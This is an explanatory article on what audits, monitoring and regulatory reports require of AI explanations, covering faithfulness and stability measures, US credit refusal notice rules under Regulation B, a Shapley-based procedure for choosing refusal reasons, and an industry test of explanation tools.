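# What audits, monitoring and regulatory reports demand of AI explanations

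## Explanations, their properties and the uses made of them

An explanation of an AI system's output is a statement or data object that someone offers as an account of why the system's model produced that output. Lenders, hospitals and courts now use models whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a model rejected one applicant and accepted another. Policymakers have mostly responded by asking for explanations. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), a set of case studies from American and European regulation, cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability.

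What would count as a good explanation is harder to settle. An explanation can misrepresent the model. It can come out differently when someone computes it again. Or it can describe the model accurately in terms that are useless to the person who has to act on it. Researchers discuss these failings as failures of faithfulness, of stability and of alignment with the reader. (Alignment in this sense is a property of an explanation. Model alignment, the question whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, is a different matter.)

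### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Suppose a bank's model rates an application as too risky. The attribution might give missed payments +3, heavy credit card use +2 and long employment −1. Missed payments raised the risk score most, and long employment lowered it a little.

Many tools compute these numbers as Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The user first picks a reference profile to compare against, such as an applicant the bank approved. The tool then switches the features one by one from the reference profile's values to the applicant's and records how much the score changes each time. The change can depend on which features have already been switched, so the tool repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. A feature's Shapley value is its average change, and these values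 add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score.

A toy model with three features, A, B and C, illustrates this. Its score is 0.9·max(A, B) + 0.1·C. All three features are 1 in the input, which scores 1, and 0 in the reference profile, which scores 0. Whichever of A and B switches from 0 to 1 first raises the score by 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each goes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.45. C raises the score by 0.1 in every order. The Shapley values are therefore 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which sum to 1. Three features have only six orders, but ten have more than three million, so practical tools often sample orders instead of using them all.

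A rationale is a subset of the input identified as important, with no numbers attached. If a text classifier marks a film review as negative, the rationale might be the words "a dull, lifeless script". Keeping only the few features with the highest numbers turns an attribution into a rationale.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved an applicant if she had owed 2,000 dollars less on her cards. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Chen, Subhash and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how the literature defines explanation properties, says that the output should change if the person acts on the explanation. A counterfactual need not include the feature that weighed most in the decision, and one refusal can have many counterfactuals.

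Reasoning traces are the newest of the four. A trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. Asked whether a parcel that leaves on Monday and takes three days will arrive before Friday, a model may write "Monday plus three days is Thursday" and then answer yes. An attribution tool works on a model from outside, after the fact, whereas the model writes the trace itself. Even so, the trace may be closer to an argument for the answer than to a record of the computation. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended explanations that serve as arguments in a talk summarised by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. On his definition, an explanation conveys why a conclusion is valid and need not reflect what the model did. Such explanations are reasonable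 to want, but they don't help someone who is trying to find out what the model did.

### Who reads an explanation, and what they do next

Auditors use explanations to reach a finding. Stumpf and colleagues describe auditing as the way to find out whether a system meets specific criteria, such as fairness or safety. The auditor may be an accredited body such as the German TÜV, a regulator, an interested individual or even the developer, provided the auditor is as objective as possible about the capability in question. Most such criteria concern the whole system, so an explanation of a single decision can reveal a problem but can hardly show that the system meets them. Stumpf and colleagues list faithfulness, stability, the auditor's actual understanding of the system, and coverage (explanations for as many cases as possible) among the things that matter in an audit. They also list the auditor's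 self-reported trust in the system, which is an odd criterion because an auditor's job is to doubt the system.

Monitoring differs in that it happens while the system is running. A person or a program watches the explanations as they come in and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, after which somebody inspects or stops the system. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) contrasts real-time human oversight with auditing. In real-time oversight, an explanation has to arrive early enough for the overseer to reject a bad input or correct an error, whereas auditing stretches over time and across organisations. A slow, thorough explanation may therefore suit an auditor but be useless as an alarm. An alarm also must not go off when nothing has happened, so stability matters more in monitoring. For reasoning traces, researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a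 given monitor can detect a target behaviour from what it sees, compared with a baseline.

A report is written to fulfill a duty to explain, either to a regulator or to the person the decision affects, and a rule sets at least part of what the explanation must contain. In the United States, for example, a creditor that refuses an applicant must send her an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. If those are the true reasons, the creditor has done its duty, whether the applicant corrects an error in her file, tries again in a year or ignores the notice.

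None of these uses amounts to accountability by itself. *Five policy uses* adopts Metcalf and colleagues' analysis, in which accountability requires someone who provides information, a forum that judges it, and consequences that follow from the judgment. When a developer explains its own model to its own staff and then decides what to do, it provides the information, judges it and sets the consequences. Even if the explanation were perfect, the developer would have a conflict of interest and nobody outside could force a change.

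### Faithfulness and three ways to measure it

Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Some authors call it fidelity or correctness. It does not depend on whether the model's reasons are good. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation names the postcode.

It is hard to check whether an explanation matches the model's internal reasoning, because there is rarely a separate, true account of that reasoning to compare it with. The usual test is to alter the input, run the model again, and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for input x, defined so that a higher score means more support for the output being explained.

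Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests an attribution. Let φ be the list of attributions and I a perturbation, that is, a list of the amounts subtracted from each feature:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of ( φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )²

The product φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results, which gives the fall in the score that the attribution predicts. The inner bracket is the actual fall, so lower infidelity means a closer match between the two.

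Two further measures test a rationale R. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when the model receives only the rationale. A low value is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the model receives everything except the rationale, and a high value is good.

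The two tests give opposite results in the toy model, although both seem like reasonable tests of the same thing. In the table, a removed feature has the value 0.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.1 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.1 |
| {A, B} | 0.1 | 0.9 |

{A} is far more faithful than {C} by sufficiency, since A alone brings the score to 0.9 and C alone only to 0.1. But {C} is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because removing C lowers the score by 0.1, while removing A leaves B to replace it and the score doesn't change. The two measures also rank longer rationales differently. Among the pairs in the table, {A, C} is best on sufficiency and {A, B} on comprehensiveness.

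Suppose A is a protected characteristic such as sex, and B is another variable that carries the same information. An auditor who deletes A and correctly calculates that the score does not change cannot conclude that the model does not depend on sex, because the score may still depend on it through B.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which perturbations are chosen. One example is the pair made up of the Shapley values (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and the attribution (0, 0, 0.1), which credits only C. If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, each with equal probability, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.1. The Shapley values then have an infidelity of 0.135, and the attribution that credits only C has zero. If the perturbation removes all three features at once, the score falls by 1. The Shapley values predict that exactly, while the other attribution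 predicts 0.1 and has an infidelity of 0.81.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves the general point with a four-feature model and three attributions of one output. Each attribution ranks first on one of the three measures, and the one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two. Constructed cases show that reversals can happen, but not how often. The paper also cites experimental evidence from Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for saliency maps (attributions over the pixels of an image) and found that the metrics did not measure one common notion of fidelity.

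Another weakness of all these tests is that the altered input, such as a sentence with half its words deleted or an applicant with an impossible combination of values, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The score may then fall because the input is strange, not because the missing part mattered.

### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues split any faithfulness measure of this type into three parts: a set of altered inputs on which the model runs again (the comparisons), a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison (the assessment), and a way of turning the assessments into one number (the aggregation). If reasonable measures reverse each other's rankings, they do not conclude that faithfulness is a confused idea or that all but one of the measures are wrong.

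| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbed inputs, from a distribution the evaluator picks | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall in the score; smaller is better | Average |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the rationale kept | How well the score holds up | Average (a single comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input with the rationale removed | How far the score falls | Average (a single comparison) |

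They rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each new version ranks every pair of explanations the same way as the original. Most take an average at the end. One of them, faithfulness correlation, replaces random subsets of features and computes the correlation between the changes in the score and the summed attributions.

The decomposition supports a diagnosis of why measures of faithfulness differ. People could hold rival conceptions of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. The measures could be noisy instruments for one fixed quantity, in which case better instruments would converge. Or "represent the model accurately" could be an incomplete instruction that different people have completed differently. Shanklin and colleagues argue for incompleteness, and their best argument does not need the formal apparatus. Accuracy is always the accuracy of some claim, and an explanation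 does not specify which claim it makes. The rationale {A} can mean that A is enough to produce the score, which is nearly true in the toy model, or that the score depends on A, which is false when B is present. Sufficiency tests the first reading and comprehensiveness tests the second, so they measure different things.

The intended use therefore has to justify the choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues name three kinds of grounds for these choices: the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purposes of the disclosure. These grounds do not always suffice. In their test case of credit refusals, the setting supported some choices but left others open.

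The framework admits only measures based on the model's scores on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a stricter conception, on which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation actually runs through it, but the framework rules out any measure of that kind. Their finding that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy is therefore partly a result of which measures they included. They restrict the conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and it should not be extended further. This limit matters for language models, because the question of whether a reasoning trace drives the answer or merely accompanies it may well involve rival conceptions of faithfulness.

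### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it, or when the input changes in ways that should not matter. A tool that samples feature orders or perturbations at random can give "missed payments" as the top reason on one run and "card use" on the next, for the same applicant and the same model. An auditor who relies on such explanations has a problem even before anyone checks whether they are faithful to the model.

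Nearby inputs are the case that researchers have formalised most. Write E(x) for the explanation of input x, as a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with this measure, which resembles what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant:

L(x) = maximum, over all x′ ≠ x within distance r of x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary distance. L(x) is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input within a small neighbourhood. A low value means the explanation is stable. Because L(x) is a maximum, one unusual point can determine its value, so some researchers prefer the average change over the neighbourhood, which is also easier to estimate by sampling.

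A tool that gives "payment history" as its explanation for every applicant has L(x) = 0 everywhere and returns the same result on every run. It is perfectly stable, but its explanations contain no information about any individual applicant. A stability score is therefore meaningful only after another test has shown that the explanations reflect the model's behavior.

A faithful explanation can also be unstable. Suppose an attribution for the toy model reports the slope of the score in each feature, which faithfully describes how the model responds to tiny changes. With A = 1 and B = 0.99, the whole slope of 0.9 belongs to A. With A = 0.99 and B = 1, it belongs to B. The explanation flips even though the score is identical and the inputs are almost identical, and the ratio in the formula is 90. Here the instability is in the model, and an explanation that smoothed it over would be less faithful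 to the slope. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection that a tight bound on L makes explanations insensitive to all small changes of the input, including those that alter the prediction, which are the ones that matter to an applicant just short of the approval line. The definition in Stumpf and colleagues avoids that objection by requiring similar explanations only where similar inputs also get the same output, though the toy example would still fail it.

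When a bank retrains its model on newer data, the attributions can shift even if the refusals stay the same. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic methods for evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) chose not to require explanations to agree across different models trained on the same data. Two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful tool should then give different explanations. This difficulty is unavoidable in monitoring, because attribution drift, a change over time in a deployed model's attributions, may reflect new applicants, a new model or a noisy tool.

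Different explanation tools may also identify different drivers for the same model and case. This concerns consistency between tools, not the stability of any one tool. According to the studies that *Five policy uses* reviews, data scientists usually run several methods and have no reliable way to choose when the results conflict. They tend to favour methods that look better grounded in theory, newer or closer to their own intuition.

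### Alignment with the reader

Alignment is the property of an explanation that is easiest to mistake for quality. It has two parts. The first is plausibility, or how well the explanation agrees with what its reader already knows and expects. The second is how well its form and content suit its use. A loan applicant needs a short explanation that points to something she can change. A person vetting a risk predictor for a hospital or a court needs a far more complete one and, as Chen and colleagues remark, will not mind spending time on it. Chen and colleagues also see a tension between faithfulness and brevity, because a few short reasons cannot describe everything a complex model does.

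Fit is a reasonable demand, but plausibility can mislead, especially in an audit. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "bird". If a heatmap highlights the bird, the model may be relying on the bird and the heatmap may be faithful. But the model may instead be relying on the background while the heatmap is wrong, and the two errors together produce a picture that any reader would accept. A heatmap that highlights the background is also ambiguous, since either the model or the explanation tool may be at fault, but it at least makes people look again.

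Explanations in words can mislead in the same way. A creditor could give an innocuous reason, such as a short credit history, for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues give this as a reason why notices to refused applicants must be faithful. An auditor who knows lending would find a short credit history a sensible reason and move to the next file. The more closely an explanation matches what a competent lender would have said, the less likely anyone is to check it. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

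Human approval therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness, and the two may not even correlate. In their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues scored agreement with human annotators separately from faithfulness. They thought that measuring faithfulness in particular needed more research, and seven years later it still does.

### A surplus of metrics, and an order among properties

There are many measures for evaluating explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, counting only metrics that need no human subjects. Timo Speith, in another talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, reported nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. Many had overlapping or synonymous names, so what one author calls robustness another may call stability. A vendor that says its explanations "score well on fidelity" therefore gives very little information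 unless it also names the measure and the comparisons behind it.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* proposes ordering properties by which ones presuppose others. In this ordering, trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness, so it is pointless to pursue them first. The arrows in the paper's diagrams represent practical prerequisites, not logical or causal laws. The paper works through two cases, human oversight and mandatory audits before a product reaches the market, and the role of a property can differ between them. Resilience, for example, protects people from harm in the oversight case but is something the auditor has to establish in an audit. The researchers based the structures on a literature review and their own judgment, and they acknowledge that other experts could draw them differently and that no large-scale empirical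 test exists.

It is still hard to dispute that accountability needs faithful explanations, because a forum that judges a company by an unfaithful explanation isn't judging the company's actual model. But the proposal also counts faithfulness among the properties that researchers can already formalise and evaluate, and the toy model's A, B and C show that this leaves out a lot. Before testing whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to decide, based on its use, whether a reason it names has to be enough for the outcome or whether the outcome has to depend on that reason.

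## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before they used models that were hard to interpret. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, and a federal regulation, Regulation B, implements it. The duty applies when a creditor refuses credit on roughly the terms the applicant requested, closes an account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. The creditor must either give the applicant the principal reasons or disclose the right to request them. For a new application, it must do this within 30 days of the application being complete. It cannot say only that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score.

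Shanklin and colleagues trace two purposes in the legislative history. Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, and it wanted applicants to learn from those reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes examples of reasons lawmakers had in mind in 1976, including a short residence in the area and a recent change of job. An applicant who knows the reason can address it, or can discover that the lender had the wrong data. A 2021 review, *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, treats the notices as part of a wider system of recourse against decisions based on inaccurate records.

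### What the reasons must be

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, gives its official interpretation of these rules in *Comment for 1002.9*. The stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the creditor uses a scoring system, it may give only factors that the system scored, and "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". These requirements demand faithful explanations because they forbid both giving false reasons and omitting principal ones.

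The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice is therefore a rationale, and it need not indicate whether a factor was too high or too low. The regulation does not specify how many reasons to give, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

A creditor must disclose its actual reasons for refusing credit, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. If the age of her car was a reason, for example, the creditor must say so. This rule is sensible because a lender that could choose among plausible reasons could also hide the others.

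The reasons must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If the model's score is high enough but a loan officer then turns her down, the creditor must give the officer's reasons, even if the model scored the same factors. A notice that accurately explained the model's score instead would be false. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must name the bankruptcy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that rely on credit scores to disclose the key factors behind them, but that disclosure does not satisfy ECOA.

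For choosing the reasons, the CFPB gives two example methods. The creditor can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. Or it can compare her with the average of all applicants. Any other method will do if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. The two can disagree, as this invented scorecard illustrates:

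| Points for | Applicant | Average of barely approved applicants | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Use of credit limits | 20 | 35 | 30 |

Compared with applicants who were barely approved, the applicant scores 5 points lower on credit history and 15 lower on use of her credit limits. Compared with all applicants, she scores 20 points lower on history and 10 lower on use of limits. A creditor that gives only one reason could properly give either history or use of limits. Even for a simple scorecard, "the principal reason" depends on the comparison used, and the law leaves that choice partly to the creditor.

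### The rules since 2025

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full when a complex algorithm makes the decision. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of its sample notice forms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", pending a review. Its reasons concerned guidance in general. It argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were mostly non-binding. It did not argue that complex models are exempt. The duty that the circulars interpreted is set out in the statute and the regulation, so it still applies to lenders that use neural networks.

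The CFPB made a larger change on 22 April 2026, when it issued a final rule amending Regulation B. According to the agency's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews new federal rules for Congress, lists the same three subjects, but not the notice duty, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

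The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. A coalition that includes the National Fair Housing Alliance had sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports a briefing schedule that runs to 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. Both suits challenge the three amendments, so the notice duty should remain whichever side wins.

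The amendments do affect how useful a notice is as evidence of discrimination. Under the new text, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, a neutral factor can still be unlawful if a creditor uses it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to disadvantage people. A notice is weak evidence of that. If a model relies on a factor that carries the same information as sex, the creditor can accurately name the factor without telling the applicant about its connection to sex.

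In the 2025 Federal Register notice, the CFPB also announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes require. It pointed to other enforcers with overlapping powers, including the banking regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and the states, whose attorneys general can sue under the federal consumer finance law. Enforcers like these need to check the reasons lenders give, because a refused applicant can't tell a false but sensible reason from a true one.

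### The Wells Fargo procedure

The CFPB's example methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no such points, so a bank that uses one has to construct them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, propose a way to do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

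The procedure starts by grouping features that measure much the same thing. Nair and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features grouped into five factors: balances, age of credit history, utilisation (how many accounts are more than half drawn), delinquency, and inquiries (lenders' requests to see the credit file). Grouping prevents comparisons with customers who could not exist. For example, two of the delinquency features count overdue accounts, one over the last six months and one over the last twelve. A tool that changes one feature at a time could have the model score a person with two overdue accounts in the last six months and none in the last twelve.

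Next, the bank chooses an approved reference profile. In the demonstration, this is a strong applicant at the 75th percentile of each feature, with no overdue accounts and no inquiries.

The bank then divides the difference in risk between the two profiles among the factors. It measures risk in log-odds, f = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default, because models of this kind usually add up their effects on that scale. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

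E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] }

where D stands for the declined applicant's values and A for those of the approved reference. The first bracket is the effect of factor 1 when factor 2 has the applicant's value, and the second bracket is its effect when factor 2 has the reference value. With more factors the same averaging runs over every order of switching, which gives the Shapley value. This version is called baseline Shapley because it uses a single reference. Five factors need only 32 runs of the model, so the bank can compute the result exactly, and it comes out the same every time.

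Finally, the bank names the factors with the largest contributions. The demonstration uses a refusal threshold of p = 0.25 and a reference with p = 0.016. The two declined applicants have p = 0.294 and p = 0.858.

| Factor | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Utilisation | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.476 |
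| Inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Total difference in log-odds | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant would hear about her credit history and her inquiries, the second about delinquency and credit history.

A bank has to group features before it calculates their Shapley values. When Nair and colleagues treated all ten features separately, the second applicant's credit history received 1.565. It rose to 1.785 when they grouped the others, although credit history itself had not changed. The two balance features received a total of −0.173 when treated separately and −0.328 as a group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) states that a group's Shapley value is not, in general, the sum of its features' values, so a bank cannot run a standard tool on single features and add up the output. The same paper warns that a group may be too broad for a notice. A large contribution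 from "revolving credit" could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant who wants to check her file needs to know which.

Nair and colleagues also constrained their network so that more delinquencies or inquiries could never lower the predicted risk. Without this constraint, a model might count a clean record against somebody, and a notice that just lists "delinquency" would not reveal the problem, since it need not state whether the factor raised or lowered the risk. The constraint did not reduce accuracy in their test, though the data were simulated. The constrained network had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) of 0.797 on test data, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one.

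The demonstration shows that the procedure is practical and that its reasons look sensible, but it is a weak test of faithfulness. The contributions add up to the total difference, as Shapley values always do. Shanklin and colleagues prove that naming the largest contributions gives the highest possible score on a weighted version of faithfulness correlation, one of the measures they break down into comparisons, assessment and aggregation. A bank that evaluated its notices with that measure would therefore be guaranteed the highest score. Whether the notices are faithful depends on the choices built into the procedure, especially the reference profile and the treatment of factors that act together.

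### Choosing the approved applicant

The threshold of 0.25 is −1.10 in log-odds. The first applicant is at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. But the procedure compares her with the reference, which is at −4.12, so it explains a difference of 3.24. About 93 percent of that difference lies on the approved side of the threshold. Most of the explanation is therefore about why she is not an excellent customer, although she asked why she was refused the card.

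Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, and the purposes of the notice support this choice. The notice has to explain why the lender refused credit rather than approving it, and the applicant wants to know where she fell short of qualifying. Shanklin and colleagues also cite the CFPB's first example method, which uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. This argument is weaker because the second example method uses the average of all applicants, so the interpretation permits a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one.

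The Wells Fargo procedure can use such a reference because it works with any approved profile. A bank can also use several references, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives a formula for averaging the contributions over them. If the model is a scorecard whose factors add, and the references are all the barely approved applicants, each factor's average contribution equals the gap between the applicant's points on that factor and the average points of those applicants. This is the CFPB's first method. The procedure can therefore extend an accepted method to models that have no separate points, which is a better argument for it than any general property of Shapley values.

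Comparing a refused applicant with the nearest approvable profile makes the reasons less stable. Nair and colleagues point out that the bank estimates the approval threshold from data, so the nearest approvable profile is uncertain. Models built from decision trees add another problem because their predictions change in jumps. Two applicants with almost identical files can fall on opposite sides of a jump, and no reason based on the difference between them will sound adequate. Averaging over many barely approved applicants should reduce both problems.

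The reference can also hide a reason, because a factor with the same value in both profiles receives a contribution of zero. Nair and colleagues mention the option of using the nearest approvable profile that differs only in features the applicant can easily change. This is attractive as advice, but if she cannot easily change the age of her credit history, the reference will share it, and the notice will omit credit history however heavily the model weighed it. The CFPB's ban on excluding a principal reason does not allow that omission. For the same reason, a bank should fix its rule for choosing references in advance and apply it to everyone. Otherwise it could choose a reference for each applicant that keeps an awkward factor out of the notice.

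### When factors act together

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the procedure omits the most useful reasons. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. In the formula above, the first bracket for short history is 4, because utilisation is high, and the second is 0, because utilisation is not high. Short history therefore contributes 2, as does utilisation. A notice that gives two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries and omit short history and utilisation.

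Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the applicant's log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. She is 9.5 above the reference. If the model refuses anyone more than 6 above it, correcting her utilisation would bring her to 5.5 and get her the loan, while correcting only delinquency would leave her at 6.5 and correcting only inquiries at 7. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, she would have no reason from the notice to look for it.

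Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that a bank should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. In their second case, the penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the single-factor method credits neither. The same is true of A and B in the earlier toy model, where each could stand in for the other.

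The formula gives 2 to each factor in the second case as well, since the brackets are now 0 and 4. Baseline Shapley cannot tell the two cases apart:

| Penalty of 4 applies when | Correct history alone | Correct utilisation alone | Correct both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both are adverse | −4 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| either is adverse | 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 |

For the applicant these are opposite situations. In the first, one correction is enough. In the second, one correction is wasted effort.

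Shapley values divide a joint effect among factors without counting it twice, which is an advantage if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. Regulation B does not define the term that way, and a notice without numbers does not report shares. The notice's educational purpose favours the factors whose correction would help the applicant most, but gives no general rule for finding them. Shanklin and colleagues are right to leave the question open, since the legal texts do not settle it.

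### Criteria for a notice

Some criteria follow directly from the official interpretation. The model must have scored every factor that the creditor names, and the refusal must have come from the model. A reviewer can check both against the list of inputs and the decision record, without an explanation tool.

The purposes of the notice suggest two tests of whether it is complete. In the first, the reviewer keeps the named factors at the applicant's values, sets all others to the reference values and checks whether the model still refuses. If it approves, the creditor has left out something that the refusal depended on. In the second, the reviewer sets only the named factors to the reference values and checks whether the model now approves. If it doesn't, an applicant who fixes everything on her notice will be refused again. These are the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, applied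 to the model's decision instead of its score. Regulation B prescribes neither, but a creditor whose notice fails them will struggle to defend it as complete or useful.

In the first interaction example, the notice that names delinquency and inquiries fails the sufficiency test. On their own, those two factors put the applicant only 5.5 above the reference, and the model would have approved her. No other pair passes either. A notice with three reasons passes only if it includes both the short history and the high utilisation. So the fixed length of the notice was part of the problem. Naming all four factors would have solved it and is within the CFPB's suggested limit.

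The number of reasons should vary between applicants. In Nair and colleagues' data, the threshold is 3.02 above the reference. If the contributions roughly add, the first applicant's credit history (1.925) would not have led to refusal without her inquiries, while the second applicant's delinquency (4.476) was enough by itself. These are only the minimum needed for refusal, so the second applicant's credit history may still be a principal reason that the creditor has to disclose.

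Both tests depend on the reference profile. As the reference moves towards the threshold, fewer factors are enough for a refusal, but the applicant has to correct more of them to get approval. A reviewer therefore cannot interpret a pass without knowing the reference.

Stability matters less for a single notice than for a lender's notices over time. Exact Shapley values do not vary from run to run, but retraining or even reconfiguring a model can change the reasons given to the same applicant. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* recommends testing for this and using constrained, stable models. A lender can score a fixed set of old applications before and after each update, then check whether each changed reason reflects a change in the model. If two factors are nearly tied for the last place on a notice, a small update can swap them, and the simplest remedy is to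 name both.

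## A test of explanation tools against three lending duties

The Wells Fargo demonstration ran one procedure on simulated customers. A lender choosing a tool also needs to know how several tools compare on real credit files, and whether a tool that finds good reasons for a notice also helps with the lender's other legal duties. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research organisation, studied both questions with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) is the July 2023 version of the study, which first came out in 2022. It tests one set of tools on three duties: giving applicants the reasons for a refusal, checking whether a model disadvantages a protected group, and managing the risk that a model behaves differently when conditions change. The researchers knew of no other public, independent test of commercial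 tools against lending rules. The results describe the tools of that time, and vendors have had three years to change them.

### Data, models and tools

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a new credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Each record had 652 features, such as balances, late payments and recent inquiries. The models predicted whether the person would fall seriously behind on a card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within 24 months. The researchers used 312,715 records for training and 337,737 for testing.

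Blattner and colleagues built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 of the 652 features. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a larger neural network used all of them. On the test data, the AUC was 0.820 for the logistic regression, 0.802 for the small network, 0.871 for XGBoost and 0.860 for the larger network. They call the first two models simple and the other two complex, but only relative to each other. Even their logistic regression is probably more complex than the models lenders used before machine learning.

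Seven companies supplied tools: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The published results don't show which company did what, so readers can learn which methods worked but not which vendor to hire. The researchers added open-source versions of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs around one applicant, then uses the linear model to rank the features. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

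Because the bureau insisted on masking some of the feature names, the companies couldn't fully use their knowledge of credit, and nobody could test the step where a lender turns a technical feature into the wording of a notice.

### Three criteria

Blattner and colleagues judged the tools on fidelity (their word for faithfulness), consistency and usability. Consistency is mainly agreement between tools on the same model and applicant. Usability is whether the information helps its recipient act as the particular regulation intends, so each duty needs its own test. For a refused applicant, they looked for a feasible route to approval within a year, and for a lender checking for discrimination, a fairer model of similar accuracy.

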